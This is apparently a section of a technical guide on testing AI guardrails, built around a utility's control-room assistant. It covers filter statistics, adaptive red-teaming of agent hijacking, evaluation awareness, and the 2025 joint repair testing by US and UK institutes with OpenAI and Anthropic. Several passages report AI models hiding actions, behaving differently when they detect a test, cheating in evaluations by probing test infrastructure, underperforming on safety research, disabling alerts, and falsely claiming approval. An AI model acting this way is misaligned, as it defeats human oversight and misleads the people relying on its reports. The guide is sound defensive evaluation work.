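These ranges assume that the scorer is right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking an automatic scorer against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide, from a group of ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, builds on NIST's draft. It does not cover safeguard testing, but guardrail testers need this check at least as much as anyone. If the scorer detects only half of the bypasses, 300 trials with no reported bypass can rule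 out a true rate above about 2%, rather than 1%. False alarms inflate the failure count. If 10 of 10,000 runs are real failures and the scorer wrongly reports a failure in 1% of the others, about 100 of the 110 reported failures would be mistakes.

### When most alarms are false

A filter can have low error rates on a test set and still produce mostly false alarms in use, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter detects 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter catches 95 attacks but also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

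The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of requests that are hostile, d is the share of hostile requests that the filter detects, and f is its false-alarm rate on harmless requests. If every alarm leads to a block, d is 1 minus the bypass rate and f is the false refusal rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of software that tries to predict an AI system's bad behaviour, uses the same formula to adjust its results to realistic rates of misuse.

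The next table keeps the filter the same and changes only the number of hostile requests.

| Hostile requests per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

The top row resembles a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless requests. On that set, 99.5% of the filter's alarms would be real, but operators would see a much smaller share of real alarms in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes the same objection to F1, a common score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. A benchmark's designers choose how many hostile cases to include, usually far more than occur in use, so a filter's F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to how it will perform in use.

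Reviewing 5,095 alarms at three minutes each would take about 255 hours. Staff would dismiss around 53 false alarms for each real one, and they might well start to dismiss real ones too. Better detection would barely help, since even perfect detection would add only five real alarms. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.01%, about half of the alarms would be real.

Another remedy is to check fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks should make up a larger share of cases. The utility could, for example, save its strictest check for reports that lead the assistant to request a switching operation. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much trouble each one causes. A phone call to confirm a large bank transfer causes little trouble, so a bank can accept more false alarms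 there than if it were blocking routine calls.

Nobody at the utility knows how many hostile reports will arrive next year. The same work recommends stating the share of alarms that are real across a plausible range of attack rates, as the table does. It also recommends pairing each attack in the test with a harmless message that shares its surface features, such as urgency or a claim of authority.

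### Two filters that miss the same attacks

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, it seems natural to add another. Suppose filter A and filter B each miss 10% when tested separately. The share that gets past both is:

combined miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on the attacks that A missed

Suppose guardrails A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that A misses, so together they miss 10% × 10% = 1% of all attacks. But if B misses half of the attacks that A misses, the combined rate is 10% × 50% = 5%, five times as many.

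Testing guardrails A and B separately doesn't show how many attacks would get past both. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks, they could have 10 misses in common, for a combined miss rate of 1%, or 50, for a combined rate of 5%. If they missed exactly the same attacks, the combined rate would be 10%, and B would add cost without stopping any more attacks.

Overlap between filters A and B is likely when their vendors train them on the same public collection of attacks, or when both use the same underlying model. To measure it, testers should have B score every attack, including those A blocked. If they send B only what gets past A, they learn the combined rate for that arrangement, but not how well B would work if an attacker found a new way past A.

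Using two filters can also increase false refusals. If A and B each wrongly hold back 3% of ordinary reports, the pair will hold back between 3% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Ideally, the two filters would make different mistakes on hostile reports and the same mistakes on ordinary ones, but two off-the-shelf products are unlikely to do this.

Even a carefully measured combined rate applies only to the attacks in the test. An attacker who knows about both filters won't pick attacks at random from the list of 1,000. After finding one that gets past both, the attacker will probably try similar ones.

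### Fixed attacks and new ones

Developers can prepare for a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can use others, so testing with a fixed set can make a system look more secure than it is. A January 2025 study by NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, is still a useful demonstration of how large this effect can be. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the study.

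The team used AgentDojo, a free set of agent-hijacking tests from ETH Zurich, to attack an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then one of the most resistant in AgentDojo's tests. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on randomly selected tasks in a simulated office and tested them on other tasks they had set aside, so a high score couldn't come from tailoring the attacks to the practice tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, which suggests an attacker doesn't need to know the target's workplace in detail.

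The model was the same in both measurements. Someone who had seen only the 11% would have thought it fairly safe, and would have been right about the old attacks. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither figure describes an agent that the utility might buy now.)

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the utility's system cut off a sender after five suspicious reports, that chance would fall to about 5%. A limit on attempts can therefore protect the utility more than a modest improvement in the filter.

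The 2025 study also tested repeated attacks. Trying each of five hostile tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the five tasks probably had different success rates. For example, if one attack always works and another never does, their average success rate is 50% no matter how often each is repeated.

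For this reason, applying the formula to an average can overstate an attacker's chances. NIST recommends looking at each task separately, both for this reason and because the tasks do different amounts of harm. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The attack that made the agent run a malicious program was both serious and often successful. In the utility's case, one average for "misfiled a report" and "opened a breaker" would hide how often attacks opened a breaker, which is the number most people care about.

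Good attackers can also get more information from each trial. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign has a 90% chance of breaking a bad system and a 10% chance of breaking a good one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is bad fall by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence that a system fails 0.05% rather than 0.1% of the time would take about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts. But testers would learn nothing from a campaign that was equally likely to break good and bad systems. An attack's success rate on one system is therefore a poor measure of how informative the attack is. Testers should also know its success rate on a weaker system, for which they can use the unguarded version.

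In November 2026, the AI Security Institute reported a case study in which the choice of attacks could make a monitor look more reliable than it was.

Fixed tests remain useful because anyone can repeat them exactly, whereas a new group of red-teamers may be better or worse than the last. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the agency's draft guidance, presents automated benchmarks as a good option for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they can't meet every objective. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* includes tests on existing datasets among the evidence a developer might collect, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks. It also recommends regular reassessment as new jailbreaks appear.

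A utility that can run only a fixed test should choose its attacks carefully, because attacks that beat only weak models would make most new products look secure. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round.

### Counting the effort

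UK AISI's 40-fold difference between two models came from another kind of measure, the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several people at UK AISI, describes a fuller method. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. The testers plot the time each red-teamer spent against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer grades each answer by comparing it with the unguarded model's answer, as Anthropic did when it tested its classifiers.

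The method also replaces account bans with time penalties, because real bans would interrupt the red-teamers so often that they would have little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the penalty. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get a new account.

The time needed to get past a guardrail matters because an attacker has alternatives to the assistant. Suppose the unguarded assistant would save someone 60 hours on a harmful project. If getting past the guardrail takes 80 hours, the attacker would do better without the assistant. If it takes 10, the attacker still saves 50. Clymer and colleagues extend this reasoning into a model that combines the hours needed with estimates of how long different people would be willing to spend. Those estimates come partly from surveys of experts, so the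 resulting risk figure can look much more precise than it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that more research is needed to connect the difficulty of an attack with overall risk.

Effort is a less reliable measure than a bypass rate in one respect, because it usually depends on a handful of people. In a hypothetical test, three red-teamers break the guardrail after 4, 9 and 30 hours, and a fourth gives up after 40. The average time to break it is unknown, because nobody knows how long the fourth would have needed. A report that leaves out the fourth person makes the guardrail look weaker than it was, and one that gives only the median, about 20 hours, doesn't show that one person needed only 4. If that person publishes the method, others can copy it in a few minutes.

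Testers and real attackers also differ in skill and motivation. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts to develop a similar attack. But NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warns that testers may not be able to match a real attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that realistic imitation is sometimes too dangerous or unethical to try. Clymer and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that their red-teamers are, on average, more competent than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and a good incentive to succeed. That assumption is about novices, so it doesn't cover a foreign state's hackers if those are the utility's concern.

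Google DeepMind favours giving the red team advantages to make up for its shorter time. It might tell the testers exactly how the guardrails work, or loosen the thresholds to make the system easier to attack. It also favours a red team separate from the people who built the guardrails, since builders and testers who work together may overlook the same weaknesses. With these advantages, a long search is stronger evidence that the guardrails work, but the hours are hard to compare with those from a test without them.

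Automation has made such comparisons even harder, because an attacker can now replace much of an expert's time with computing. Testers should record the hours, the computing cost, the tools and what the red team knew at the start. Before relying on last year's figure, the utility should have someone repeat the attack with this year's tools.

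## Whether a test result holds in real use

A good test measures how often attacks get past the filter in the testbed. The utility's control room differs from the testbed in many ways, any of which could change the result. Since a vendor can call almost any test "realistic", the utility needs to check specific features of the test: who uses the assistant, which tools and data it has, how long attackers keep trying, how long sessions last, what is at stake according to the information the model receives, and whether the tested version is the one for sale.

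### What to check

Real operators mistype equipment names, paste in half an alarm and give instructions that cover more than they intended. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Testers can capture such mistakes by having working operators spend a full shift in the simulated control room. Testers who use only scripts might never learn that operators get round the filter by pasting a held report straight into the chat.

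The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, has designed a testbed to measure what scripted tests miss. As Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, it runs each scenario in two forms. In one, a large remote panel of people does the task with a commercial AI system and reports what happened, including when they ignored the system, overrode it or gave up. In the other, software runs the same scenario through scripted chatbot sessions. People and an AI model then label the records from both forms using a shared scoring guide, so FRAME can see where real users depart from the script.

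In March 2026, FRAME was still developing the testbed and had no results. The paper's main example, about which transport jobs still need a human dispatcher, is hypothetical. FRAME also replaces high-stakes risks with safer stand-in tasks to protect its panellists, so its panels would probably show more about how a filter obstructs honest work than about whether it stops sabotage. The utility could still copy the idea on a small scale by giving the same 50 maintenance jobs to its operators and to a script.

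To make the tools and data realistic, the testbed needs working copies of the operators' software and old reports from the utility's own files, including bad scans, duplicates and out-of-date equipment names. A filter developed and tested only on clean text may miss attacks in messy text, or block all of it. Even with good copies, if the utility tests the assistant as a reader of reports and then connects it to the outage-planning software, the old result doesn't cover the new job. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "eval-deployment mismatch" and notes that it can mislead testers even when the model believes the test is real use.

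Determined attackers change approach and keep trying, and a red team can imitate this only as long as its funding lasts. Automated attacks are limited by their computing budget. UK AISI showed in mid-2026 that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A test that gives an attacking agent a small computing budget therefore shows only how the guardrail holds up against attacks with similarly limited computing.

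Testers can easily reproduce long sessions, but these tests are slow and so easy to skip. They can run the assistant through a twelve-hour shift, with its accumulated memory intact, and repeat the early attacks near the end. Short tests would miss the blackout in which the assistant takes two power lines out of service an hour apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

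The model should also have reason to believe that its actions matter. When a breaker opens, a simulated grid can respond with falling voltages, new alarms and a call from the hospital. Without these responses, the model may treat the exercise as a game, as some of Anthropic's models may have done when they attacked real systems after reading that they were in a simulation. Human operators who know that no town will lose power may also approve a request that they would check more carefully on a real shift.

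The exact version and settings are the simplest feature to check, since the utility can compare the model's version number, its instructions, the filter's threshold and the list of active guardrails with those in the test report. Testers sometimes change these settings for good reasons. In the 122 runs in which UK AISI's agents had live internet access, AISI staff deliberately enabled that access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. The institute warns that this combination of internet access and disabled classifiers doesn't reflect the models the public gets.

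### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that detects a test may change its behaviour to match what the testers seem to want, and the result will then reflect that change as well as its ordinary behaviour.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found early signs of this in September 2025. They had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, and then tested them in 26 evaluations. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports how often the models took covert actions before and after the training.

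| Model | Covert actions, before | Covert actions, after | Mentioned being tested, before | Mentioned being tested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The researchers thought that greater awareness of being tested had probably caused part of the improvement. For o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, but the trained model mentioned a test in only 4.5% of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, awareness that the model put into words can't explain most of the fall. For o4-mini, covert actions fell by 8.4 points and the trained model mentioned a test in 5.5% of runs, so stated awareness could explain more of the fall. The 4.5% and 5.5% figures don't include runs in which a model noticed a test but didn't mention it.

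*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), reported more direct evidence. A model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test and fewer when they added awareness. Hobbhahn also cited awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. The models differ, so these rates don't measure a steady trend, but they do show how quickly test awareness went from a minor nuisance to a serious problem for testers.

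According to Infobae, OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that each generation of its models detects tests more readily than the last. Stronger models notice inconsistent answers from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. They can recognise even a test built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools contradict each other. An unchanged testbed that seemed real to last year's assistant may therefore look artificial to this year's.

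In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which complicates the usual fear that models behave well only while someone is watching.

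The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. According to Infobae, the success rate was 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, 22.8% when it guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, and 46.1% overall. A model that expects an injection presumably mistakes the warning for an attacker's trick and ignores it.

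Those rates alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what the models were told. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong objective moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The researchers caution that the test cases match real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

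*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, a model from outside OpenAI. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the exercise as a test of ability rather than safety.

Apollo's tests made models look safer than they were, and OpenAI's made them look less safe. The utility's own test could err in either direction, so taking a few points off every score wouldn't correct for awareness. If the assistant interprets the test as a check of how thoroughly it follows maintenance reports, it may obey a planted instruction that it would ignore in real work. If it detects signs of a security test, it may ignore every planted instruction even with the filter off, and the testers may conclude that the utility doesn't need a filter.

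How much this matters depends on the guardrail. A small classifier that only scores text can do little reasoning about why the text is there, and a network limit works the same way regardless of the agent's reasoning. Refusal training and written instructions are more vulnerable because they depend on how the model responds.

Testers usually count how often a model recognises a test by reading what it writes, which gives only a minimum. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examines models that adjust their behaviour without mentioning the test, and concludes that monitoring outputs will systematically miss them. The newest models may be even harder to test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

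Test awareness also leads models to mistake real use for a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's logs of real use, the models mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. A model that makes this mistake could do more damage than one that correctly recognizes a test.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists the main remedies: making the test more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Making a testbed convincing takes more than a realistic setting. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

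The utility's testers could use a check from Hsu and Arnesen that works even if the test isn't perfectly disguised. They could run the same hostile reports three times, once with no stated purpose, once with the true purpose and once with a false one. If the assistant's behaviour hardly changes, its guess about the test probably matters little. If it changes a lot, nobody should expect the original figure to hold in the control room.

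### When the agent cheats

A model can also distort a result by taking a shortcut. The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (21 July 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal in a way the task wasn't meant to permit. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

The institute studied its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into simulated systems, within limits, to find a hidden string of characters. Models cheated without being prompted to. Their methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking the machine they were running on, and probing the test software to see if it would leak the answer.

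All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). These figures include failed attempts and are minimums, because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed some. More capable models didn't cheat more often. The institute thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

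Neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning reliably uncovered the cheating. When asked, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said the rules allowed it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. Testers therefore need records of what the agent did, as when they read the breaker's position from the grid model.

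A shortcut's effect on the score depends on whether it works and whether anyone notices. If it works and goes unnoticed, the model looks more capable than it is. AISI staff read the test records by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, have kept such cases out of the institute's published results. This takes time and doesn't always make a test's results usable. The institute says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. NIST's testing centre has built a tool to search its old test records for cheating, because published scores that looked sound may include shortcuts that nobody was looking for at the time.

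Cheating can also make a guardrail look more effective than it is. Suppose an unguarded agent appears to complete a harmful task in 40 of 100 runs, but in ten of those 40 it copied the proof of success from the test software. With a network limit in place, the agent can't reach that software and really completes the task in 15 of 100 runs. The limit seems to have prevented 25 harmful outcomes per 100 runs, but it prevented only 15. The testers should close the shortcut and repeat both sets of runs. They should also keep the ten cheating runs as evidence, because they show that the agent ignored the test's rules and that written rules do little to restrain it.

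In one of UK AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the institute's test infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. The institute says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Someone who looked only at the score would have seen an ordinary failed task.

Cheating rates vary much more in a newer set of tests by Gray Swan, the company behind the agent competitions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios differ from UK AISI's, so these figures aren't evidence of progress since July. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor's. Its low rate could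 therefore mean that it rarely cheats or that it recognises tests of cheating.

### Small changes in the setting

A model may change its behaviour even when it neither cheats nor notices a test. UK AISI researchers study this in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (24 April 2026), where they develop methods for finding out when and why models act against their users' intentions. Guardrail testers can look for such effects by changing one factor at a time and comparing the results, as they did with the filter.

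The institute's later work on GPT-6 Astra shows how much one feature can matter, since adding a single sentence about scope prevented most of the full attacks. OpenAI found another example when it gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and 16% in the other, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

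That finding should worry anyone who uses AI models to help test guardrails, because writing attacks on a filter is safety research. If the model does weaker work when it recognises the purpose, the filter will face weaker attacks. Testers can check for this by having people or a different model write some of the attacks and comparing success rates.

Testers of the control-room assistant can usefully vary conditions such as the time pressure, the operator's tone, the number of unfinished tasks and whether anyone answers a request for approval. If a single change causes the assistant to open a breaker in a test that was otherwise safe, they can either prevent that condition in the control room or add a guardrail for it.

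### From fixed tests to daily use

No single test reproduces all of these conditions, so the utility should collect evidence in steps, starting where a failure can't hurt anyone.

| Evidence | What a good result rules out | What it can't rule out | What would count against the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Frequent failures against known attacks | New attacks and rare failures | A known attack opens the breaker, or the filter holds back too many ordinary reports |
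| Adaptive test | Bypasses that this red team could find with its time and tools | Bypasses that need more skill, money or luck | A bypass that the team can repeat |
| Simulated control room | Frequent failures caused by the mix of tools, data and tasks | Failures that depend on something missing from the simulation, or on the model's belief that it is real | Harm or obstruction that didn't appear in simpler tests |
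| Supervised trial | Frequent failures in ordinary work at this site | Rare failures, and skilled attacks if nobody attempts one | A supervisor has to stop a harmful action that the guardrail allowed |
| Monitored deployment | High rates of the failures that monitoring can detect | Failures that monitoring misses, and attacks nobody has tried yet | A confirmed incident, or a bounty report that staff can reproduce |

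A failure at an early step is usually more informative than a success. If a known attack opens the breaker in a fixed test, the utility can tell that the filter is flawed without running a trial. Blocking every known attack only justifies moving the filter on to the next test.

Automated auditing belongs with the adaptive tests. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models, and Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources. A long list of findings may therefore be due to a better auditor rather than a worse model. The findings also don't show how often such behaviour happens in real use.

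The simulation step can draw on real records, as OpenAI did when it used past conversations to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the situations are representative because real users produced them. OpenAI says the realistic context also seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. The main weakness of replaying conversations is that it shows only risks common enough to appear in current traffic, so it misses attacks that nobody has tried. The utility also has no conversations to replay until it has used an assistant for a while, so at first it can draw only on old reports.

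In a supervised trial, the assistant could read the live inbox and propose switching operations, and an operator would decide whether to carry them out. The consequences would be real rather than simulated, but a person could still stop a harmful operation. The supervisors should record every harmful proposal, even those that were easily stopped. If they count only blackouts, the guardrail will appear to have prevented harm that the operators prevented. The operators will also probably pay closer attention during a three-month trial than they will two years later.

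Monitored deployment gives the most realistic evidence and can reveal failures that testers didn't think to look for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which investigates AI systems' behaviour. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, which is enough to study in detail. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

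A deployment without incidents is weak evidence that a filter works. If 100 in every million reports are hostile, a utility that receives 10,000 reports a year should expect about one attack. It would then learn almost nothing about the filter from a year without an incident, since a filter that stopped only half of all attacks would have at least an even chance of the same result. The utility can learn more by sending harmless test attacks to the live inbox, with the switching command disconnected, and counting how many the filter catches.

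A bug bounty pays outsiders to report ways past the guardrail, which brings in people who try things the utility's own testers wouldn't. One reproducible report is enough to show a weakness, but the utility can conclude very little from receiving no reports unless it knows how many people looked, how long they spent and whether the prize was worth their time.

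## From test findings to repairs and release decisions

After a reproducible bounty report comes in, someone still has to find out which part of the system failed, repair it, and check that the repair stops more than the reported attack.

### Finding the layer that failed

Suppose a hidden instruction in a scanned maintenance report makes the assistant open a breaker in the simulated control room. At least four faults could have caused this, and the testers need the logs to tell them apart.

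| What the logs contain | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A low score from the filter, which took the report for a harmless one | The filter's judgement | Train the filter on attacks of this kind |
| A high score from the filter, but the assistant received the report anyway | The software between the filter and the assistant | Fix the bug and leave the filter alone |
| No score, because scanned reports skip the filter | The configuration | Send every type of report through the filter |
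| A request for approval that nobody answered, then the command | The approval rule | Treat silence as a refusal |

More than one of these can be true. If the filter missed the report and the approval rule also failed, improving only the filter would hide the approval rule's fault until another attack got through.

After the repair, the testers return the grid to its starting state and repeat the old attack many times. Suppose the attack used to work half the time. If it now fails ten times in a row, the repair almost certainly had some effect, because an unrepaired system would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of resisting all ten attempts. But ten failures are also compatible with an attack that still works about a quarter of the time.

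The testers then try variations on the old attack, and red-teamers who know what the repair was try new ones. The testers also rerun attacks that earlier repairs had stopped, since a change in one place can undo a fix in another. Finally, they send in the ordinary reports again to check whether the vendor stopped the attack by making the filter hold back every scanned report.

### Why repaired attacks make poor proof

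Once the vendor has trained the filter on an attack, the filter may block that attack only because it has learned that specific example. Testers therefore keep a held-out set of attacks that the vendor never sees and nobody uses for repairs.

Suppose the testers have 400 hostile reports built on 20 methods of attack, and the filter misses 10% of them. They give the vendor every report based on 14 of the methods and hold back the rest. After retraining, the filter misses only 1% of the reports the vendor has seen. If it misses 2% of the held-out reports, the repair also works on methods the vendor wasn't shown. If it still misses 9%, the vendor has mostly fixed only the examples it was given.

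The testers should divide the attacks by method, not at random. A random split would put rewordings of the same attack in both sets, so the held-out reports would be hardly any harder than the ones the vendor had practised on.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable the more it is used. A vendor who submits 20 versions of the filter and gets a score for each can keep the version that happens to score best, even without seeing a report. The testbed should limit the number of submissions, return one overall score, and replace the set from time to time. When a held-out attack succeeds, the testers must either keep it secret for future tests or show it to the vendor so the vendor can fix the weakness. If the assistant is already in use, they should usually show the attack to the vendor and write a replacement.

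### The joint testing of 2025

The best-documented example of repair and retest is the work that CAISI, the American centre, and UK AISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. When the American institute signed its first agreements with the two companies, NIST already said that the institute would suggest possible safety improvements in close collaboration with its British partner. OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025.

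The testers had much more access than any customer. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its guardrails, models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and some other protections so that the testers could attack one component at a time. Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes of its classifiers and a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully guarded. It also shared its detailed content policies, live classifier scores, and documents on the design and known weaknesses of its guardrails. A tester who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after changing an attack knows that the change helped, while a customer would see only two blocked requests.

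#### The flaw in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer and can use websites where its user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built before they attacked the released version.

The team found two new software vulnerabilities. At first it thought OpenAI's other security measures made both useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent-hijacking attack and bypassed those measures in about half of its attempts. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

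A conventional security team might have rated the two vulnerabilities as minor, and a team that tested only the model might never have found them. The utility could have the same problem if one contractor tests its network and another tests its assistant. OpenAI doesn't report how the attack, or variations on it, performed after the fix.

#### Guardrails against biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI followed the full cycle more closely. Starting in May 2025, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks in the guardrails against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI used findings from earlier tests to build special configurations for later ones.

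The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering changes to the products, corrections to how OpenAI enforced its policies, and extra training for the classifiers. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it exposed faulty configurations that let harmful material enter or leave without any moderation, a problem that classifier training could not have fixed.

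By the end of testing, UK AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that an ordinary attacker who set off so many flags would probably lose the account before finishing the attack. That inference is plausible but untested, because OpenAI had turned off bans for the test.

One of the repairs also shows how hard it is to separate making a repair from testing whether it works. OpenAI says it made its monitoring more robust by "improving and measuring it against" a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. If the company used the same jailbreaks for both purposes, its measurement shows that the repair worked on those jailbreaks but is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. The institute's later rounds of new attacks are better evidence, although neither party published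 bypass rates from before and after the repair.

#### What Anthropic changed

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found prompt injections that bypassed the classifiers, and several ways of disguising harmful text. Anthropic patched the injection flaws and trained its detection systems to recognise more kinds of disguise.

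After testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that the weakness lay in the design of its guardrails and restructured them to deal with the whole class of attacks, rather than blocking only that one. The exchange classifier that Anthropic described in 2026 may have come out of this work, since it addressed similar attacks, but the company's post doesn't specify the new structure. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its guardrails when it published its account.

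#### Who is telling the story

Nearly all of these details come from the two companies, including the AI Security Institute's favourable verdict on OpenAI's guardrails, which OpenAI published. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the collaboration took place and that in-depth access made the work possible, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST does the same.

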